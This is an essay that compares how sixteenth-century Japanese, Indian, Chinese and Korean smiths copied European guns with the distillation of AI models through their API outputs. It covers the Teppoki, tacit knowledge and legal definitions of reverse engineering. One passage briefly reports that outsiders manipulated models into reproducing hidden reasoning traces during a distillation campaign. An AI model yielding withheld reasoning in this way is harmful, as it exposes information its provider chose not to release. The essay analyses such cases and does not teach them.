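# Copying captured guns compared with distilling AI models through their outputs

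## Two ways of copying a technology without its plans

A copier who cannot get a maker's plans can still work from what the maker sells. In the 1540s, Portuguese traders brought guns to Tanegashima, a small island off southern Japan. The island's lord bought two, and within about two years local blacksmiths were making their own. AI companies now face distillation, which also starts from the product. A rival asks a strong AI model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) describes two years in which OpenAI, Anthropic and American officials publicly accused Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation. The smiths' speed raises the question of whether training on a rival's outputs makes imitation easier still.

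Whether one way of copying is easier than another depends on everything the copier needs to produce a working equivalent: access to the original, skill, tools, money and time. Together these make up the barrier to imitation. A copying method can nearly eliminate one of these requirements without reducing the others.

The Japanese half of the comparison comes mainly from the *Teppoki* ("Account of Firearms"), which the Zen monk Bunshi wrote in 1606 for the son of the lord who bought the guns. In *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan*, Murai (2002) translates its main passages and argues that the Portuguese first came in 1542, a year before the date given in the *Teppoki*.

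### The parts of an arquebus

The gun was an arquebus, a shoulder-fired weapon that the gunner loads from the front and fires with a burning cord. The *Teppoki* describes it much as someone with no word for it would: two or three feet long, heavy and straight, with a passage inside that is closed at one end and a small opening in the side for fire.

That is a fair description of the barrel. The gunner puts in powder and then a lead ball. The powder burns, and the hot gas drives the ball out of the open end. The gas also pushes backwards, against the breech plug, the part that closes the rear of the barrel. A plug that leaks wastes some of the shot, and a plug that blows out can injure or kill the person holding the gun. (This was the part that defeated the Tanegashima smiths until a foreign blacksmith showed them how to make it.)

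The lock is the firing mechanism. According to *Matchlock Mechanisms*, a text from Japan's land and tourism ministry (MLIT), the earliest guns had no lock, and the gunner put a flame to a small hole at the back of the barrel. This worked well enough for a cannon on the ground but badly for a gun aimed by hand. A matchlock has a spring-loaded arm, the serpentine, that grips a smouldering cord. When the gunner pulls the trigger, the arm snaps forward into a pan of priming powder, and the flash sets off the main charge inside the barrel. The stock is the wooden body that holds the metal parts together and lets the gunner steady the weapon.

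Japanese workshops split the work among a blacksmith, a woodworker and a mechanist, according to MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel*. The blacksmith's part is the least obvious from the finished gun. He wrapped a sheet of wrought iron around an iron rod, forged it into a seamless tube, screwed a block into the tail end and honed the inside to an even width. For more expensive barrels, he also wound strips of metal around the tube to strengthen it.

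An arquebus also needs gunpowder, a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal, and even a perfect gun cannot fire without it. Tokitaka, the lord of Tanegashima, seems to have understood this at once, since the *Teppoki* describes him assigning a retainer to learn how to make the powder.

### How a company makes an AI model and sells access to it

The AI models are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. They handle text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and companies measure and charge for use by the token. What a model does with a token depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Large models can have hundreds of billions of weights, according to *AI Insights*, a British government explainer.

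A training program sets these numbers by trial and correction, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned language and a broad range of information but has not yet been trained for any particular job.

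Later training gives the base model particular skills. Developers may show it examples of good answers and adjust its weights so that it produces similar ones. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many recent models learn in this way to write out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. All of this training uses compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

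A company that has spent this much can release the resulting model in two ways. It can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable computers can download and run. Or it can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an API, a paid interface where customers send a prompt and get back an answer. API customers never possess the model. They are like someone who can pay a gunner behind a wall to shoot at any target and can then inspect the holes, but not the gun.

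### Reverse engineering and distillation

Reverse engineering is working out how to make a thing by examining the finished product. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer (2002) define it broadly in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* as "extracting know-how or knowledge from a human-made artifact". The usual legal wording is narrower. In 1974, the United States Supreme Court described it as starting with the known product and working backward to the process behind it, and the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* describes it as taking a thing apart to find out how its maker made it.

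Samuelson and Scotchmer describe four stages of copying. The copier recognises that a product is worth copying, takes it apart to analyse it, uses the findings to develop its own product, and brings that product to market. The third stage can be long and may involve prototypes, new tooling and failed attempts. Sometimes the copier has to go back to the original because the first examination missed some necessary know-how.

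The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the United States Senate that distillation means using outputs from a more advanced model, the teacher, to improve a less advanced one, the student (Toner, 2026). The training works much like the worked-example stage above, with the teacher's answers as the examples.

In its older, stricter sense, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, and not only on the token it produces, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. Quanta Magazine concluded in 2025 that a third party could not secretly distil a closed model this way, because it would need access to the teacher's internals, though a student might still learn quite a bit from prompting the teacher. The dispute between the AI companies is about learning through prompting, which is now commonly called "distillation"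 too.

Distillation is legitimate in itself. Researchers developed it to compress large models into small ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading labs routinely distil their own models to offer customers cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. The two can involve the same computation on the same sort of data, and the difference is whether the teacher model's owner agreed.

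Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that distillation fits the pattern of reverse engineering, since the copier treats the model as a black box, feeds it inputs and draws inferences from the outputs. This seems right on the broad definition but doubtful on the narrower one, because a distiller need not discover how the teacher was made or how it works. The smith had to understand the barrel well enough to forge another, whereas the distiller leaves that part of the job to a training program and can produce a capable student without understanding the teacher any better than before.

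### Theft, hiring and independent invention

Both methods differ from stealing the maker's secrets. For a gun, those secrets are drawings, recipes and workshop practice. For an AI model, they include the training data, code, methods and weights. The weights are the model itself, so a thief who has them needs only computers and software to run it, whereas a thief with a gun's drawings still has to build the gun. Distillation yields neither plans nor weights, which is why LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects to policy debates that treat distillation as the theft of a model.

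American law makes roughly the same distinction. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secrets count theft, bribery, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy as improper means, and expressly exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. Misrepresentation also counts as improper, so a distiller who lies to get an account cannot simply rely on the exemption. Lee thinks the legal stakes depend on how the copier got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access.

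Hiring the maker's staff is another route, and a powerful one, because people carry tacit knowledge, the skill that no document or specimen contains and that is learned through practice or by working beside someone who has it. Epoch AI lists the movement of researchers between labs separately from training on a rival's outputs, and gives moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI as an example. The Tanegashima story combines learning from a sample with learning from people. The islanders had two guns to examine, but they also had instruction in making powder and, a year later, a blacksmith to teach them, so the story is not proof of what a sample can do on its own.

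In independent invention, the second maker takes nothing from the first except, sometimes, the knowledge that the technology is possible. That knowledge can help a good deal. Epoch AI recounts that several other labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length. The same essay describes a small academic team that came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The team knew the broad outline of the design but not the details, and its version scored about 80% on one accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Cases like this fall between copying and inventing, and they make it hard to tell how much each route contributed when a rival catches up quickly.

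### Behaviour, structure and process

A copier can observe more of the original with a captured gun than with an API. Behaviour is what a thing does, structure is how it is built inside, and process is how its maker made it. A person holding an arquebus can observe its behaviour by firing it to see how far and how straight it shoots, and its structure by taking it apart, measuring the bore and drawing the lock. The process is mostly hidden, because the maker has removed the iron rod at the centre of the forging and hammered the seam closed. Samuelson and Scotchmer point out that much of the know-how behind manufactured goods in general stays in the factory, so examining the goods recovers only some of it. A skilled smith can guess part of the rest from marks and materials.

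Through an API, a copier can observe only a model's behaviour, and only in response to the copier's questions. The weights, network design and training records stay on the provider's machines. Reasoning traces come closest to showing a model's inner workings, but providers often hide or summarise them. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that outsiders had manipulated its models into reproducing such hidden reasoning, and warned that it can contain information withheld from the final answer. A reasoning trace is still text that the model wrote while working, so it is a form of behaviour, though an unusually informative one, and contains none of the weights.

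An open-weight model is closer to the gun. Anyone who downloads it can run it and examine every number in it, but cannot read the data and methods that produced those numbers directly from them. Someone with a captured arquebus could likewise study its structure and behaviour but learn little about how it was made. One large difference is that copying the model's file produces a second working model, while someone who has copied a gun barrel's measurements still has to make the barrel.

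The distiller sees less of the original than the smith does, but missing information matters only if the copier needs it. A smith who does not know how to close a barrel cannot make a gun, however well he has measured the original. A distiller can train a student by other means without knowing how the teacher was trained, provided it already has a base model, the compute and people who know how to use them. Samuelson and Scotchmer observe that anyone who reads a book can see the know-how in it. A model's answers are text of the same sort, which the distiller can use directly as training material as well as for clues.

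### Bought, captured and salvaged guns

Tokitaka bought his two guns on Tanegashima, at what the *Teppoki* calls an exorbitant price, so they were not "captured", though people often describe copied guns that way. Elsewhere, copiers have worked from weapons that soldiers took in battle or that divers and beachcombers recovered from wrecks.

Whether a gun was bought or captured makes little difference to what a copyist can learn from its metal parts. The barrel has the same bore and plug, though one from a wreck may be corroded and one from a battlefield may be broken. The larger difference is that a seller may stay to explain. Tokitaka's purchase came with a shooting demonstration and lessons in powder, which a retreating enemy does not offer.

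The way a sample changes hands mainly affects who can get one. Buying a gun requires a willing seller and enough silver, capturing one requires winning at least part of a fight, and salvaging one requires luck. After that, the maker can't control where the gun goes. The *Teppoki* describes a Tanegashima retainer who had an arquebus aboard a trading ship when a storm drove the ship to Izu, far up the coast of Japan's main island. In its account, the locals watched him shoot and learned to do the same.

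Access to an API is cheaper than any of these and open to far more people, but the provider can refuse it or cut it off. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it says the Chinese labs it accuses got access through resellers and fraudulent accounts.

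## How the Tanegashima smiths copied a Portuguese gun

Most of what historians know about how Tokitaka's smiths copied his two guns comes from a few sentences in the *Teppoki*.

### The account in the *Teppoki*

Bunshi begins with a large ship of unknown origin that arrived in a small bay on Tanegashima with more than a hundred people aboard. The islanders could not understand them, but one passenger was a Chinese scholar called Goho, and the village headman questioned him by writing Chinese characters in the sand with a stick. Goho replied that the others were foreign traders and "not suspect people".

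The traders then demonstrated their guns to Tokitaka. They set up a small white target on a bank, and one of them closed an eye, fired and hit it. Their explanations reached Tokitaka through what Bunshi calls double translation. In *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, Tsumura (2024) takes this to mean that Goho put the traders' speech into written Chinese and that an islander, probably a monk, put the Chinese into spoken Japanese. Tokitaka practised until, by Bunshi's account, he never missed, and his retainer Sasagawa Koshiro learned to mix the powder.

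Tokitaka then had several blacksmiths examine the guns, and they spent months trying to forge more. In Murai's translation, their guns were "very similar" in shape to the originals, but the smiths "did not know how to close one end" of the barrel.

The following year, foreign traders landed at another bay on the island, and one of them was a blacksmith. Tokitaka regarded this as a gift from heaven and sent Yaita Kinbei to learn from the blacksmith how to close the barrel. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* calls Kinbei the country's first gunsmith. He took some time to learn the method, and "in a year or so" the island had several dozen new guns. Bunshi doesn't make clear whether that year includes the lessons.

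The smiths probably had most of a year to solve the problem by themselves, because Bunshi dates the first ship to late September and Murai notes that ships from the south usually sailed to Japan on the winds of July and August. MLIT credits the swordsmiths with recreating the guns in less than a year. That seems too fast unless MLIT means only the parts they could already make.

MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* includes a legend in which Kinbei marries his daughter Wakasa to one of the Portuguese in return for the secret of the breech. Bunshi's account of the lessons includes neither the daughter nor the bargain, and the legend is not evidence of how Kinbei learned.

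### Why the end of the barrel was hard to close

The breech plug has to withstand the same pressure that drives out the ball, and it sits close to the gunner's face. If the bore is 15 millimetres wide and the gas reaches 500 atmospheres, a plausible pressure for black powder, then pressure times area gives a force of roughly 9,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car. The plug bears this force for an instant with every shot.

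A smith could hammer a plain plug into the tube, but only friction would hold it, and repeated firing would tend to loosen it. He could also try to weld the end shut. A good weld is strong, but he could not easily inspect the inside of it and might discover a flaw only when the gun burst. No one could open a welded barrel to clean out the soot, either.

A screwed plug avoids these problems. Its thread, a spiral ridge, fits into a matching groove inside the barrel. The gas cannot push the plug straight out without tearing away the thread, and several turns of the thread share the load. Any gas that leaks has to follow the long spiral path between the ridge and the groove. The gunner can also unscrew the plug to clean the barrel.

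The thread on the plug is easier to make than the matching thread inside the hole. A smith can mark a spiral on the outside of a rod and file along it slowly, watching his work. He cannot file a spiral inside a hole about as wide as a finger, so he needs a tap, a hard steel screw with cutting edges that cut the groove as he turns it into the hole.

Surviving guns show that Japanese gunsmiths eventually worked this way. *中世日本における外来技術伝来の諸条件* (Seki, 2018), a study of how foreign techniques reached medieval Japan, describes a research group's examination of early matchlocks. The group found that from the middle of the Keicho era (1596–1615), gunsmiths filed the plug's thread by hand and cut the barrel's thread with a tap.

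This helps to explain why the smiths needed more than a finished gun. If they unscrewed the plug, they could see both threads and measure the spacing of the ridges. But they still lacked one step of the process, because the gun did not include the tool that had cut the inner thread. They would have had to work out that such a tool existed, make it from steel harder than the barrel, match its spacing to the plug's, and shape its edges to cut the iron without jamming.

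All of this assumes that the difficulty was making a screw, but Bunshi mentions only closing the end of the barrel. The screw comes from later writers. In a summary of the *Teppoki*, the Nippon Foundation writes that the breech was fastened with a screw, which the Japanese did not then know how to make. In Seki's summary, the foreign blacksmith teaches Kinbei to make the plug's screw. They are probably right, because later Japanese guns were closed with a screw and it would explain why skilled smiths got stuck. Still, the method that the research group identified dates from about sixty years after Kinbei's lessons, and Bunshi's words would also fit smiths who could not make a sound weld.

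### Sample, teaching and existing craft

The smiths already had relevant skills. Seki thinks they were swordsmiths who served Tokitaka, and that he could simply order them to take on the work. Swordsmiths knew how to judge the heat of iron, weld pieces together under the hammer and harden steel. Forging a barrel was a new use of these skills, and the smiths presumably spent the months of forging learning it. According to MLIT, some later barrels had an outer wrapping of the same steel used in swords.

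The table sets out where the islanders seem to have got each thing they needed.

| What a working gun required | Where it came from | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The design and dimensions | The two bought guns | Bunshi describes the smiths studying them |
| Forging the barrel | Existing craft, with the guns as a guide | Bunshi reports a close likeness; the swordsmiths' part is an inference |
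| Making the lock and stock | Probably existing craft and the guns | Bunshi mentions no difficulty, which is weak evidence |
| Closing the breech | The foreign blacksmith | Bunshi states it; the screw is an inference |
| Mixing the powder | Lessons from the traders | Bunshi names the retainer who learned |
| Loading and aiming | A demonstration, explanations and practice | Bunshi describes all three |

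Only one part of the gun itself clearly came from the blacksmith, but it was essential. The Tanegashima smiths could do nearly everything else, yet they had no usable gun until they could close the barrel. But the story does not show that they would never have found the answer alone. They had tried for less than a year when help arrived, and they might have found their own method with more time.

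The table omits materials because the account of the lessons doesn't record where the powder's ingredients came from. Murai quotes a Chinese work of 1562 that lists saltpetre and sulphur among the contraband the smuggler Wang Zhi carried to Japan, Siam and elsewhere. Sasagawa's recipe was of little use without a supply of saltpetre, which skill in ironworking could not provide.

### How far to believe Bunshi

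Bunshi wrote for Tokitaka's son, more than sixty years after the event, and had an obvious reason to flatter the family. In *ふたたび鉄炮伝来論*, a reply to Murai on how guns reached Japan, Udagawa (2015) argues that the *Teppoki* was written to glorify Tokitaka and credits one island with something that happened in many places. Udagawa believes Chinese smugglers brought guns from Southeast Asia to Tanegashima and other parts of western Japan in separate landings.

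Tsumura has found good evidence that Bunshi used at least one old record. Bunshi dates the ship's arrival to the twenty-fifth of the eighth month and calls it a "fire-bird" day. Japanese calendars named the days in a repeating cycle of sixty. Because months varied in length and some years had an extra month, a given date fell on a different day of the cycle from year to year, with no simple pattern. In the sixteenth century, the twenty-fifth of the eighth month was a fire-bird day only in 1543. People did not usually keep old calendars, so Bunshi could hardly have worked this out in 1606 and most likely copied it from a diary or official log.

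This is a serious problem for Murai's date of 1542. Murai assumes that two Portuguese voyages in European reports, which historians date to 1542 and 1543, are the two visits that Bunshi dates to 1543 and 1544. Moving Bunshi's dates a year earlier makes the accounts agree. It also gives the smiths time to make the arquebus that one of Tokitaka's retainers supposedly had with him when a storm drove his ship to Izu, since that ship left for China in 1544. But Murai himself has doubts about the retainer, who appears in no other source, and Tsumura thinks the European reports describe different voyages altogether. 1543 now looks like the better date for the first visit.

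But the calendar evidence covers only the ship's arrival and a test of the guns two weeks later, on a festival day that Bunshi also names by the cycle. He gives no such date for the smiths' failure or for Kinbei's lessons. Seki, following the historian Shimizu Hirokazu, thinks Bunshi worked from both written records and old people's stories, and the part about the smiths could have come from either.

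Zheng Shungong, a Chinese envoy who had been to Japan, wrote about the teaching forty years before Bunshi. In 1565 he wrote that handguns came from the land of the Franks, meaning Portugal, "whose traders first taught the barbarians of Tanegashima how to make them" (Murai's 2002 translation). Murai later took the traders to be Chinese smugglers, and Udagawa also reads the passage as support for the smugglers' role. They disagree about what the passage proves, but in both readings somebody taught the islanders to make guns.

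The visitors' identity is less certain. Murai believes that Goho was Wang Zhi, who used the same name, and that the Portuguese arrived on his ship. Nakajima (2011), in *銃筒から仏郎機銃へ*, describes growing agreement that they came as passengers on Chinese junks. Tsumura objects that the Goho in Bunshi's account behaves like a scholar, not a pirate chief, and that islanders who often saw Chinese ships would not have wondered where this one was from. The guns were "Portuguese" mainly in the sense that Portuguese traders sold them, since their firing mechanism resembles those of guns from Malacca and Java.

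Udagawa's case for several landings rests partly on Chinese and Korean records from the 1540s. According to a 1547 entry in the Ming court's annals, for instance, the Japanese had previously had no "fire-guns" and now had many. Murai objects that the term covers several weapons and need not mean an arquebus. Udagawa answers that Korean officials still used it for Japanese arquebuses in the 1590s. The term alone doesn't settle the matter, and the Tanegashima smiths had probably been making guns for two years by 1547 anyway.

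Each extra landing could have brought another gun to copy and another possible teacher. If Udagawa is right, the growth of Japanese gunmaking owed much less to the two guns Tokitaka bought.

### Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo

Seki finds two stages in the *Teppoki*'s account of how the new craft reached central Japan. First, a monk of Negoro temple, south of Osaka, asked for a gun, and Tokitaka sent him one of the original pair with instructions for making powder and shooting. Later, Tachibanaya Matasaburo, a merchant from the port of Sakai, stayed on Tanegashima for a year or two and learned about guns until he had nearly mastered them. After he went home, people nicknamed him "Teppo Mata", or Gun Mata.

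Negoro began with a sample gun, and Sakai with someone who had spent a year or more among the gunmakers. According to MLIT, swordsmiths at Negoro copied their gun, but Sakai soon overtook them and became one of the two largest gunmaking centres in the country. Tachibanaya's training may explain this, but Sakai was also a major trading port, and the Negoro story is disputed. Udagawa maintains that Tsuda Kenmotsu, the gunner who supposedly carried the gun there, had nothing to do with Tanegashima, and that schools of gunnery made up such pedigrees to impress their rivals. Seki is unconvinced, because Udagawa does not explain why Bunshi would have invented the episode or whether he could have seen the schools' secret manuals.

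The other great centre was Kunitomo, an inland village east of Kyoto. According to MLIT, Tokitaka presented a gun to the shogun, Japan's military ruler, who sent it to the Kunitomo smiths with orders to copy it. If true, this would be a clear case of smiths succeeding with a sample and no teacher, but the evidence is poor. Kunitomo's own history dates from 1633, and Tsumura thinks its author based it on the *Teppoki* and added to it. The history also puts the foreigners' arrival in 1539, several years too early. Murase points out in a student thesis, *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, that the *Teppoki* does not mention Kunitomo.

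Letters from the time give a more reliable picture of copying from a sample. Seki describes an exchange between the shogun Ashikaga Yoshiteru and Otomo Sorin, a powerful lord in Kyushu. In 1558, the shogun sent Otomo what appears to have been a gun to use as a model and asked for one like it. Otomo sent a gun early in 1559. That autumn, the shogun's official wrote back that it differed from the model, sent the model again, and asked for an exact copy.

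It is unclear from the letters what was wrong, and the shogun may have cared about details that did not affect how the gun shot. Otomo's smith may also have had foreign help, since a later compiler of the family's papers believed the smith had learned gunmaking from the Portuguese. Even so, Otomo's workshop did not produce an exact copy at the first attempt, despite having a model and fifteen years of Japanese gunmaking to draw on.

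Most gunsmiths were not trying to make exact copies. MLIT describes distinct regional styles. Satsuma guns were long and slender, with springs inside the lock, while Negoro guns were heavier, with octagonal barrels and brass locks on the outside. Udagawa argues from this variety that different foreign guns reached different places. Murai replies that Japanese gunsmiths could have introduced many of the differences themselves. MLIT also reports that the gunsmiths soon began to vary and improve the design, so the variety is not strong evidence for Udagawa's view.

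### The figure of 300,000 guns

The popular claim that Japan had 300,000 guns within about ten years of the first two comes from Fernão Mendes Pinto, a Portuguese merchant and adventurer. His memoir puts the total above 300,000 by 1556. Pinto knew Japan, but Tsumura considers him untrustworthy. Pinto claimed to have been one of the first three Portuguese on Tanegashima, but he also placed himself in China or perhaps Burma at the time.

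The claim that Japan made 300,000 guns in ten years also looks implausible. Workshops would have had to average 30,000 a year, or more than 80 a day. Tanegashima made several dozen in its first year or so. If that means about fifty, Japan would have needed 600 places producing guns at that rate from the start.

The country's rulers also did not behave as though guns were so common. When Otomo gave the shogun a single foreign gun in 1554, the official who thanked him wrote that the shogun owned many guns but none comparable to it. Five years later, Otomo answered the request for a copy by sending one and offering to order more if the shogun liked it. Murai adds that people in the region around modern Tokyo first used firearms in the 1560s, well after those in Kyushu and the area around Kyoto.

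MLIT's estimate for the 1550s is far lower, at hundreds of guns made in many different regions. Elsewhere it says gunsmiths were "quickly" making them by the thousands, but gives no date. The Nippon Foundation calls Japan the world's biggest producer and user of firearms by the second half of the century, but gives no figures. Output probably reached the thousands as the civil wars went on, and the total may eventually have been very large, but none of this supports Pinto's number for 1556.

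Even hundreds of guns from several regions would be a rapid increase for a weapon that Tanegashima's smiths had first seen little more than a decade earlier. Rival lords fighting for territory across much of the country wanted guns, and there were workers to make them. According to MLIT, swordsmiths founded many of the new gun workshops.

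## When a sample is enough to copy a weapon and when it is not

The Tanegashima smiths had two guns, skills suited to the work and, within about a year, a teacher, so their case doesn't show how much each contributed. Gunmakers in India, China and Korea had different advantages when they encountered the same European weapons, and some had samples for years before they made good copies. Comparing these cases shows more clearly what a copier can learn from a finished weapon and what has to come from elsewhere.

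### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" and summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars towards that side, which brings the bicycle upright. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling over.

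The same book has an example closer to copying. Polanyi watched a Hungarian factory try to run an imported machine for blowing light bulbs. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one went a whole year without producing a flawless bulb. The factory's staff could examine the machine as much as they liked, but presumably they did not know the small adjustments that the German operators made without thinking.

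But a single failure of this kind could have other causes. The sociologist Harry Collins found a better test in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to build the TEA laser, a new Canadian device. In a TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, an electric discharge runs across gas at ordinary air pressure. If the discharge collapses into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas, the laser produces no beam, so a laboratory could easily tell whether it had succeeded.

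Collins interviewed the scientists for *The TEA Set* (1974). None had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working one. Advice from a middleman who knew the subject but had never built the laser was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder did not always work.

The papers left out the importance of a short lead. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins explains that the lead from a large capacitor to the laser's upper electrode had to be short, or the discharge would fail. Builders who did not know this put the heavy capacitor wherever it was convenient and ran a longer lead to it.

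Anyone with a working laser to take apart could have measured that lead. A sample can therefore carry knowledge that its makers never wrote down or noticed they had, as long as the copier reproduces every detail, even those that look unimportant. Soviet engineers took this approach when they copied an American bomber.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason nobody has put it into words. He calls it relational if someone could explain it but hasn't, perhaps because it is a trade secret or because they don't realize the learner doesn't know it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group.

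Guns involve relational, somatic and collective knowledge. If the Tanegashima smiths were stuck because they did not know about the tap, their problem was relational. The foreign blacksmith could have told them about the tool in a sentence, though making a good one would still have taken practice. Judging the heat of iron by its colour is somatic, and swordsmiths could already do it. Keeping a company of gunners firing in turn, so that some of them always have a loaded gun, is largely collective, and examining a gun does not reveal how to do it.

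### Absorptive capacity

How much a copier can learn from a sample or a teacher model depends on what the copier already knows. In their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability comes largely from related knowledge the firm already has, much of it a by-product of the firm's own research.

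Their earlier paper *Innovation and Learning* (1989) puts the idea in a short equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

Here z is what a firm adds to its stock of knowledge, M is its own research, R is its rivals' research, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities. θ is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, and γ is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the available outside knowledge that the firm can absorb. γ multiplies all outside knowledge, so a firm with a γ near zero learns almost nothing from others, however much its rivals leak. γ also rises with M, so a firm that stops doing research gradually loses the ability to use other people's research.

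Cohen and Levinthal were writing about the research budgets of modern companies, so the equation fits sixteenth-century smiths only loosely. Saying that smiths copied a gun because they had the capacity is also circular if the only evidence of that capacity is the copy. Evidence of what a workshop could make before the foreign weapon arrived avoids this problem.

### Matchlocks and light cannon in Goa, China and Korea

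The table compares six attempts to copy European guns.

| Attempt | What the copiers had in hand | Who helped | How long it took | How good the copy was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goa, matchlocks | Portuguese guns and a large arsenal | Ottoman gunners, then Europeans | Three years at most | Equal to the best European guns, according to the Portuguese governor |
| Ming China, light breech-loading cannon | Portuguese cannon | Chinese who had worked for the Portuguese | About two years | Good enough to become a standard weapon |
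| Ming China, matchlocks | Imported guns, then guns captured in 1548 | A captured expert | Years of poor copies, then rapid success | Better than the originals, according to a Chinese scholar |
| Ming China, "Luzon" cannon | Mainly the craftsmen's experience | Craftsmen who had worked in Manila | Probably a year or two | Disputed |
| Ming China, heavy cannon | Guns from European shipwrecks | Gunners from Macao and Jesuits | About two decades | Lighter and cheaper than bronze originals |
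| Korea, matchlocks | A few gifts, then many captured guns | Chinese and Japanese experts | About a year for a rough equal, decades for a close copy | Eventually very close |

Goa, on the west coast of India, had the easiest start. The Portuguese captured it in 1510, and in December 1513 their governor, Afonso de Albuquerque, wrote to the king that its gunsmiths made guns as good as those of Bohemia, which then supplied Portugal with matchlocks. He added that the Goan guns had screwed breech plugs, the part that smiths on Tanegashima probably struggled to make thirty years later. Albuquerque had reason to praise a city he had just conquered for the king, but he also sent samples and one of the gunsmiths to Lisbon, where others could check his claims. In *Contractor states and globalization of the market for naval artillery technology (1500–1750)*, Cossart (2024) writes that the same gunsmith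 went to Portugal to teach his skills.

There is good evidence that Goa had absorptive capacity before the copying. The Portuguese found an arsenal there with metal guns, powder, saltpetre and the tools for making them. Ottoman gunners, who came from one of the world's great gunmaking traditions, had settled in the city after losing a sea battle to the Portuguese in 1509. It isn't clear whether the Goans learned the screw from Portuguese guns, from European craftsmen in the arsenal or from these Ottoman gunners.

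The gunsmiths also changed the designs they copied. The one surviving long gun that specialists confidently attribute to Portuguese Goa has a European-type lock and a screwed plug, but its barrel is made of twisted iron strips in the Turkish manner, and its lock spring has two arms, while earlier European lock springs had one.

The Ming dynasty copied Portuguese light cannon almost as quickly. Chinese and Portuguese forces first clashed in 1521, and according to Cossart, Beijing was producing copies by 1523. The Chinese called them *folangji*, or "Frankish guns". In Ming accounts, He Ru, a local official in Guangdong, contacted two Chinese men, Yang San and Dai Ming, who had spent years among the Portuguese and knew how they made cannon and powder.

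The design probably helped as much as the two men did. A *folangji* has a barrel that is open at the back and several separate chambers shaped like beer mugs. The gunners load the chambers in advance, drop one into place behind the barrel, wedge it tight and fire. Each chamber's walls and closed end are a single piece of metal, so the makers needed no screw to close it. Chinese founders had been casting bronze guns for about two centuries and could use what they already knew. The gun was also small, with a ball that weighed less than a pound.

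The Ming were much worse at copying matchlocks until they had a teacher. Zheng Ruozeng, a Chinese scholar of the time, wrote that these guns had reached China long before 1548 but that most makers had failed to master them. That year, Ming forces destroyed a pirate base on the island of Shuangyu and captured a foreign chief who was skilled with guns. One man then began making the guns and another the powder, and Zheng claimed that the results were even finer than the foreigners' own. The captive may have been a gunner from Satsuma in southern Japan. If so, the Japanese were teaching the Chinese to make a European weapon only five years after the first guns reached Tanegashima.

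Zheng's comparison is the closest these cases come to an experiment, since the country and the weapon stayed the same and the main change was the arrival of an expert. But the raid also brought in more guns, and a threat from pirates gave officials a reason to try harder. Not every Chinese workshop learned the whole method. Two late Ming officers complained that arquebuses overheated, one saying it happened after three quick shots and the other after five to seven. Noordam (2026), in *The survival of the Chinese handgun in the late Ming, c. 1550–1644*, discusses a theory that many of these barrels were still cast bronze instead of forged iron. If so, their makers had copied the gun's shape but used the process they already used for their own guns. Noordam's other explanation is that gunners used tight-fitting bullets for accuracy, which increased the friction.

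A sample may achieve little when nobody much wants the weapon, as happened in Korea. The Korean court's annals report that in 1545 a Chinese castaway taught the government arsenal to make a gun that fired metal pellets. In a test, every shot missed a target forty paces away. The Chinese blamed the powder, saying that the Koreans had given them willow charcoal instead of the fir charcoal they used at home. This may have been an excuse, since powder makers elsewhere prized willow. The officials decided that the gun was worse than their own. In 1554, a Japanese visitor's gun was well made but weak and hard to light, and he too blamed bad powder. When envoys from the Japanese island of Tsushima presented several matchlocks in 1589, the court put them in storage.

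The Japanese invaded three years later with thousands of such guns. In 1593, the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin reported that his men had studied captured guns and forged iron ones that shot just as hard. He had worked out that the Japanese guns owed their force to their long barrels. He admitted that the copies' firing mechanism differed slightly from the Japanese one. This is the best example here of copying from samples without a teacher, though it rests on Yi's own report.

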